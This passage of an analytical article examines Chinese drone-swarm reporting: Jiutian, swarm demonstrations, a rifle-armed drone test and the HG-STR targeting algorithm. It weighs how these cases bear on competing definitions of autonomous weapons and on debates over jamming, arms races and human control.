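### What other sources show

Jiutian, a large uncrewed aircraft that first flew in December 2025, is the best evidence that China is building a drone mothership. Seton Hall University says it can carry dozens of small drones, while DroneXL says up to 100. Defense Magazine's *Jiutian SS-UAV* compares it with Gremlins, an American military research programme that aimed to recover small drones in flight. Jiutian, by contrast, is meant to overwhelm defences with large numbers of drones that it does not recover. Its first flight did not show that it can release a coordinated swarm.

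A retired US Air Force pilot quoted in SlashGear's *China's New Drone Mothership Could Shift The Balance In Its Favor* dismissed Jiutian as "a gigantic missile magnet". SlashGear answered that China would be unlikely to use it without control of the air, which is reasonable. Jiutian supports the idea of a Chinese mothership in Chen's stories, but a big, slow aircraft that needs control of the air is poorly suited to flying to the American mainland, even with refuelling. It also doesn't make a Mach 5 version any more likely.

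The swarms with the best evidence are simpler groups of fixed-wing drones, many launched from trucks. An article on the website of the China Aerospace Studies Institute, a research centre of the US Department of the Air Force, records a flight of 117 fixed-wing drones in June 2017, then a world record. It also describes a film from the 2016 Zhuhai air show, in which the state-owned China Electronics Technology Group Corporation (CETC) and Tsinghua University combined footage of a real, unarmed swarm with computer animation of drones diving into a missile launcher. At the 2022 show, according to EurAsian Times, China exhibited a light vehicle that could launch 18 drones at once.

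The numbers have since grown. In January 2026 the state broadcaster CCTV showed a test by the military's National University of Defence Technology and reported that one person could control more than 200 fixed-wing drones launched from several vehicles. Rediff's *One operator, 200 drones* (2026) took this from an SCMP report, which a colleague of Chen's probably wrote, since no story about the film appears in his feed. The drones divide the work among themselves, some scouting, some jamming or acting as decoys and others attacking, so the soldier doesn't have to fly each one. Researchers watch the drones' status on a screen. The figure of 200 is for how many drones one person can control, and the test may have flown fewer.

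Two months later, CCTV broadcast a demonstration of Atlas, a system made up of a launch vehicle, a command vehicle and a support vehicle. *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026), an article in the state newspaper Global Times, called it the first full demonstration of the system. CETC has made a similar but smaller claim, that one person can control 96 drones, and its engineers say the drones can finish a mission together with no signal. Hosford (2026), in *China’s Civil-Military Drone Fusion*, an analysis for the American think tank the Foreign Policy Research Institute, finds this somewhat more credible because Chinese civilian companies have made similar claims. Those companies are also selling something, so their claims are weak support. The military also chose what to film, and no opponent was trying to stop the drones.

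CETC's own research institute has been more candid than the company's engineers on television. It warned in September 2026, Liang reported, that "hundreds of drones flying together" may look impressive without being effective in combat. The institute rated Chinese swarms of identical drones as mature, able to regroup after losses or lost communications. But it said more work was needed on combining different kinds of drone under jamming, spotting small targets against a cluttered background, adapting tactics to an enemy, and coordinating across air, land and sea. It also criticised duplicated projects and too much attention to hype, and called for realistic drills. CETC has an interest in more funding for research and testing, but as a state defence company it has little reason to invent shortcomings.

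Those gaps overlap with those Emilie Stewart found in Chinese patents in an October 2023 study for the US Air Force's institute. According to Asia Times, Stewart noted that more computing power on board means a heavier drone or a shorter flight, that larger swarms crowd the radio spectrum and suffer delays, and that cities and mountains limit what the drones' sensors can detect. She also said the failure of one drone could cause a whole mission to fail, a weakness that CETC now says its swarms have largely overcome. Chen also reported a communication problem, which Shi described as the challenge of getting the small drones in the splitting design to communicate quickly with each other.

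The China Aerospace Studies Institute's *Survey of PRC Drone Swarm Inventions* explains that the bamboo-forest flight, a drone light show and reports of swarms launched from an aircraft carrier had led American defence officials to speculate about China's intentions. China's defence establishment had published no doctrine, strategy or research plan that would reveal how it meant to use swarms, so Stewart turned to patents. Patents are an imperfect substitute, because an inventor can patent something that never works, and the survey included applications as well as granted patents. These limits matter for Chen's stories, which often move from what a laboratory has built to what the Chinese military would do with it. The demonstrations since 2023 support Chen's broad picture of a country investing heavily in swarms, but offer much less support for the particular missions in the headlines.

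| System | Main source | Evidence | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting drone | Chen, from the Nanjing paper | Stable flight, joined and apart | Flight test |
| Hypersonic carrier | Chen, from Ma's paper | Aerodynamic figures and simulations | Simulation |
| In-air refuelling | Chen, from project scientists | Two aircraft docked | Flight test |
| Ultra-large underwater drones | Chen, from parade and satellite images | Visible hulls | Built; performance unknown |
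| Naval "Great Wall" | Chen, from naval researchers | Written plan | Concept |
| Jiutian | Aviation and defence media | First flight of the carrier | Flight test |
| 200-drone swarm | CCTV, relayed by SCMP and Rediff | Film of a military university's test | Flight test |
| Atlas | CCTV, relayed by Global Times | Film of a full launch sequence | Demonstration |

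## What do the stories imply for the debate on lethal autonomy?

Governments negotiating over lethal autonomous weapons care more about who or what chooses a drone's target than about how far it flies. Most of Chen's drone stories contain little about target selection. A drone that docks with a tanker or splits into six is hard to engineer, but a person could still choose all its targets. The three most relevant stories describe a network that links sensors to weapons, a drone that fires a rifle, and software that assigns targets to a swarm.

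### What counts as an autonomous weapon?

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, calls a weapon autonomous if it selects targets and applies force to them without human intervention. A person switches on or launches the weapon, which then strikes when its sensors detect something that fits a general description, such as the heat of a tank engine. That person doesn't know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when. By this definition, some weapons, such as naval mines, have been autonomous for decades.

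China proposed a much narrower definition in 2018. A weapon has to meet all five of these conditions:

- It carries a lethal payload.
- No human intervenes or exercises control at any point in the task.
- Nobody can stop it once it has started.
- It kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets.
- It learns from its surroundings and extends its abilities beyond what people expected.

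Few armies would want a weapon that met all five conditions, mainly because of the fourth. A commander has little use for a weapon that can't tell the enemy from its own side. China can therefore support a ban on such weapons while giving up almost nothing, and its diplomats have suggested one modelled on the protocol against blinding lasers.

China later divided autonomous weapons into unacceptable ones, which have the five characteristics, and acceptable ones, which stay under human control and can be suspended at any time. A weapon that picks its own targets and can't be recalled, but attacks selectively and learns nothing new, fits neither category.

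The Chinese military's own definition is broader. Its 2011 dictionary defines an AI weapon as one that destroys targets automatically, according to the American think tank Brookings (2020). A dictionary entry isn't a policy, but under this one Chinese officers could call something an AI weapon that Chinese diplomats don't want to ban.

### A network like Skynet?

On 26 September 2025 Chen published a story headlined "Could PLA's AI-powered kill web evolve to a Skynet?" Skynet is the artificial intelligence that makes war on humanity in the Terminator films. The story begins with the films' human fighters attacking Skynet's central node and finding that the network has no single point of failure. Chen wrote that China "appears to be building a real-world analogue", a resilient kill web driven by AI. He made the comparison himself and did not attribute it to a scientist.

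The China Aerospace Studies Institute defines a *kill chain* as one sequence of steps connecting sensors, networks and weapons to produce an effect on a target. It defines a *kill web* as having several such sequences, so if a satellite is lost, a drone's data might still reach the missile through a ship. A *kill mesh* has so many possible routes that algorithms have to choose among them, which makes it more resilient but less predictable. An "AI-driven" web that repairs itself sounds more like a kill mesh than a kill web.

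The comparison works for resilience, then, but Skynet is frightening because it decides to kill people, and a network can reroute its data without deciding anything of the kind. An officer could choose every target while software chose the path by which the coordinates travelled. Chinese writing on the subject can be vague on exactly this point. A 2025 journal article by Wang Chaochen and others, which Asia Times summarises, credits kill webs with "local autonomous decision-making". That could mean choosing a radio link or choosing a ship to sink. (Wang's article may not be among Chen's sources.)

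At the Zhuhai air show in November 2024, the Chinese arms manufacturer Norinco played a video of its Intelligent Precision Strike System. Defense One (2025) described the system in the video as doing almost everything autonomously except giving the commands to fire. The video is promotional material, but it shows a person giving those commands.

That person may decide very little. If one soldier supervised 200 drones, the number that Chinese state television says one person can control, and each drone found a target within the same ten minutes, the soldier would have an average of three seconds per target, which is close to no human approval.

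The Chinese defence ministry has also used the Terminator comparison. According to TRT World, its spokesperson Jiang Bin warned that letting algorithms make life-and-death decisions could one day bring about the films' dystopia, and said that weapons "must be put under human control". Jiang also criticised countries that use a lead in AI to seek military dominance, so the warning was partly diplomatic. Human control is still China's stated policy, although no independent body in China can hold the government to it.

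### Twenty shots at a board

Chen's *Chinese army rifle-wielding drone gets 100% hit rate* (25 January 2026) reports a live-fire trial of a drone carrying a standard infantry assault rifle. Hovering 10 metres up, the drone fired 20 single shots at a board 50 centimetres square and 100 metres away, and all 20 hit. RBC-Ukraine's *Chinese drone scores 100% hits in military tests* (2026) reports that the company Wuhan Guide Infrared and the Chinese army's special operations academy developed the drone together.

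Twenty hits from 20 shots do not establish a hit rate of 100 per cent. If every shot has the same chance *p* of hitting, and no shot affects the next, the chance of 20 hits in a row is $p^{20}$. The lowest hit rate compatible with the result at 95 per cent confidence is the one that would produce 20 straight hits only one time in 20:

$$p^{20}=0.05,\qquad p=0.05^{1/20}\approx 0.86$$

The test therefore supports a true hit rate of about 86 per cent or more. A drone that hit 90 per cent of the time would still get a perfect score in roughly one test in eight.

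The grouping of the shots is more impressive than the count. Half landed within a radius of 11 centimetres. If shots scatter around the middle of the board in the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 98 or 99 per cent would hit it. But twenty shots give only a rough measure of scatter, and the estimate is for a stationary board at a fixed distance. A person who runs, takes cover or shoots back is much harder to hit.

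The drone would have scored the same whether software or a soldier watching its camera had picked out the target board, so none of this bears on who selects the target. An accurate rifle makes a remotely operated drone more useful and an autonomous one more dangerous, and the test doesn't show which kind the developers want.

### Software that assigns targets

The HG-STR algorithm is the clearest case of machine targeting in Chen's reporting. SCMP's headline called it a "kill-them-all" algorithm. PulseAugur's *Chinese scientists develop drone swarm algorithm for 100% target kill rate*, an aggregator's record of the story, lists Chen as the author. The excerpt of the story in Feedbagel's *Chinese research team develops HG-STR algorithm for autonomous drone swarm targeting* credits a peer-reviewed study with the first known algorithm that can achieve a 100 per cent kill rate at the speed of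 modern warfare.

In *Autonomous decision-making method for integrated reconnaissance and strike operations*, Zhang, Fu and colleagues (2026) wanted to keep a swarm working when its radio network breaks into fragments and each drone sees only what is near it. Most of the team works at Northwestern Polytechnical University, and China's natural science foundation and a national laboratory for airborne sensing funded the work.

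HG-STR stands for Heterogeneous Graph Spatio-Temporal Reasoning. A graph here is a set of points joined by links. Each drone keeps its own graph, with different kinds of points for drones, targets and areas to search. According to IBTimes UK's *China's Alleged 'Find And Kill Them All' AI System Sparks Fresh Concerns*, a drone's point holds its position, speed and remaining ammunition, and a target's point holds its location and the amount of damage still needed to destroy it.

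A neural network identifies which links matter most at that moment. A memory keeps earlier sightings available when the drone loses sight of something, and another part of the software selects which of its neighbours' information to use. The drone then decides jointly which object to deal with and how much of its resources to commit. With three known targets and two unsearched areas, for example, it picks one of the five and, if it picks a target, decides how much ammunition to use. A lower layer of software carries out the decision.

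In a simulation described by IBTimes UK, ten drones found and destroyed every assigned target in an area of 100 by 100 kilometres, taking 6.6 milliseconds per decision. That is 1,000 square kilometres per drone, nearly the area of Hong Kong.

The paper's abstract does not include the 100 per cent figure. In it, Zhang and colleagues report that the swarm kept a success rate of 94 per cent when they severely cut its communication range, and that it completed 37.14 per cent more of the task than older rule-based methods. The perfect score and the resistance to lost communications therefore probably come from different runs, though SCMP's readers could easily take them as one result. Cutting the radio range also only roughly simulates enemy jamming, which can corrupt signals as well as shorten their reach.

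According to SCMP's summary line, the "smart web" identifies objects as friend, foe or terrain. But in a graph of this type, the programmer normally specifies what each point represents. If that happened here, the drones never had to work out whether a truck belonged to an army or a farmer, because the simulation had already labelled it a target. Recognition is the part of targeting where a mistake can kill the wrong people, and nothing in the abstract suggests the team tested it.

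DroneXL was right to be sceptical of the 100 per cent score, noting that a perfect score in a simulator reflects the simulator as much as the software. But it also wrote that the swarm reads ridgelines, forests and the jammers around a radar site, while the abstract mentions only drones, targets and search areas.

### How the answer changes with the definition

In August 2025 Chen also reported a proposal by Chinese military scientists to mine the waters near the Paracel Islands where an American submarine, the USS Connecticut, hit a seamount in 2021. A crude mine that explodes when a passing hull sets off its sensors fits the ICRC definition of an autonomous weapon better than the rifle drone does.

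| Case | What chooses the target? | Autonomous by the ICRC definition? | By China's 2018 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kill web | Unclear | Only if the network can order a strike itself | No, if it strikes selectively |
| Norinco system | Software may propose; a person orders fire | Probably not | No |
| Rifle drone | The test does not show | Only if software selects the target | No, if it fires selectively |
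| HG-STR | Software, from labelled targets | Yes, if armed drones use it and nobody approves each strike | No |
| Paracel mines | The mine's sensors | Yes | No, unless they learn |

HG-STR is the best example of why the wording matters, because a ban on China's terms would leave it legal. On an armed drone it would meet the first of China's conditions, and it would meet the second once the drone lost contact with its operators. Whether it would meet the third is arguable. Nobody could recall a swarm that no signal reached, but the attack would end when the fuel or ammunition ran out. HG-STR would not meet the fourth and fifth conditions, because it attacks only what it treats as a target and its memory of a flight doesn't give it new abilities.

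A swarm using HG-STR doesn't fit China's "acceptable" category either, because people must be able to suspend such a weapon at any time, and HG-STR is designed to keep the swarm operating when they can't reach it. An engineer could add a rule that makes the drones turn back after a few minutes without contact, but an enemy could then easily send the swarm home with a jammer.

The United Nations has not settled which definition should prevail. In December 2023 the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on autonomous weapons by 152 votes to 4, with China among the 11 states that abstained. A second passed a year later with 166 votes in favour. The votes show how many governments want limits, but neither resolution is binding. Negotiations on an instrument have run mainly under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, whose expert group had a mandate to report to the treaty's review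 conference in November 2026. Members of the convention decide by consensus, so a single government can block any rule, including one that defines autonomous weapons more broadly than it wants.

### Does jamming leave armies a choice?

The argument for treating stories like Chen's as an early warning starts from the fact that a remotely piloted drone needs a radio link, which a jammer can cut. Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande make the case in a 2026 report for the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, which Asia Times cites. Their solution is a machine that receives a general goal from its operator, plans its own route without satellite navigation, and identifies and attacks targets itself. If only such drones work under jamming, every army has a reason to build them, regardless of what its diplomats say.

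Considerable evidence supports this. HG-STR was a response to broken communications, and other countries besides China are interested. In 2021 a United Nations panel reported that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya had been programmed to attack without a data link to their operators, although it did not establish that one had chosen and killed a person by itself. The Decoder's *Thousands of procurement documents show how China's army wants to weaponize AI* reports, citing research at Georgetown University, that the PLA has asked suppliers for both drone swarms and autonomous decision-making systems. These requests show that the PLA wants such systems, but not that the systems work.

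But a jammed drone that has to find its own way, as the bamboo-forest drones did without satellites, doesn't also have to choose whom to attack. A soldier can lock it onto a target before it enters the jammed area. It can also turn back, or trail an optical fibre, which radio jamming doesn't affect. A fibre limits range and can snag, though, and a lock doesn't help against a target that nobody has found yet. Human pilots still direct most drones in the war between Russia and Ukraine, according to IBTimes UK, despite years of intense jamming.

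So jamming gives militaries a reason to let drones choose their own targets, but doesn't force them to. The reason is strongest for missions like the one in the HG-STR simulation, with a large area, hidden targets and no contact with base. There is little reason to do so when a drone is attacking a known bridge.

### Do the stories feed an arms race?

The opposing view is that the stories make Chinese weapons sound readier than they are, and so encourage other countries to match something that doesn't exist. The "kill-them-all" headline, for example, made a simulated result sound like a battlefield order, and other outlets repeated the 100 per cent figure. Experts told Euronews (Desmarais, 2026) that the true extent of China's military AI remained unclear, and the article itself drew on an SCMP report about jamming drones up to 5,000 kilometres away.

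It is harder to show that a newspaper story has changed what any government does. American officials don't have to rely on SCMP. Trevithick (2026), in *China's Surging AI-Fueled 'Kill Web' Battle Networks*, reported that Senator Mike Rounds, who sits on the Senate's armed services and intelligence committees, told a defence forum that AI was entering China's targeting networks "at a lot faster pace than we could have imagined". Senators on those committees receive classified briefings. Rounds may still be wrong about the pace, but his access to those briefings weakens the idea that press exaggeration drives the alarm.

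The stories may matter more to the public argument over a treaty. Someone who believes that China already has swarms that kill everything they find may conclude that a ban would restrain only the countries that obeyed it. That reader would have more reason to think there is still time for rules after learning that ten simulated drones attacked targets someone had labelled for them.

### Would Chinese commanders give up the decision?

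Some doubt that the PLA would delegate killing to machines, because it keeps tight control over command. The best recent evidence comes from Lim (2026), in *China’s Military Says AI Can’t Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*. Lim searched more than 145,000 articles published between January 2018 and June 2026 in the *People's Liberation Army Daily*, the military's official newspaper. The number stating that a human commander has the last word when AI is involved rose from 45 in 2018 to 153 in 2025. The number of articles about AI grew more slowly, from 967 to 2,513.

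Lim counted phrases by keyword and is careful about what the counts show. The newspaper publishes nothing without official approval, so its articles record the position the institution has committed to, not what its officers believe. The newspaper also accepts that a commander may give a machine limited autonomy while keeping the power to intervene. That power is of little use if the enemy has cut the commander's link to the machine.

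In January 2026 the defence ministry announced investigations of Zhang Youxia and Liu Zhenli, the last two men at the top of the military with substantial operational experience. Only one of the six members whom Xi Jinping appointed to the Central Military Commission in 2022 remains, a disciplinary officer who has never commanded troops in the field. Lim argues that Xi's distrust of the army's competence explains both the purges and the enthusiasm for AI. A leader who doubts his generals may find software more attractive, contrary to the usual argument from command culture.

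The opposite could also be true, since a leader preoccupied with control may not want weapons that could stop responding to commands. The purges don't show which is right, and they are not evidence that the PLA has authorised any machine to choose targets.

The newspaper's principle that a human must make the final decision and bear responsibility for it would not prevent the use of autonomous weapons. A commander who orders a swarm to destroy every enemy vehicle in a 100-kilometre square meets both requirements. If the radio then fails, the drones will choose each vehicle themselves, which makes them autonomous weapons under the ICRC's definition.
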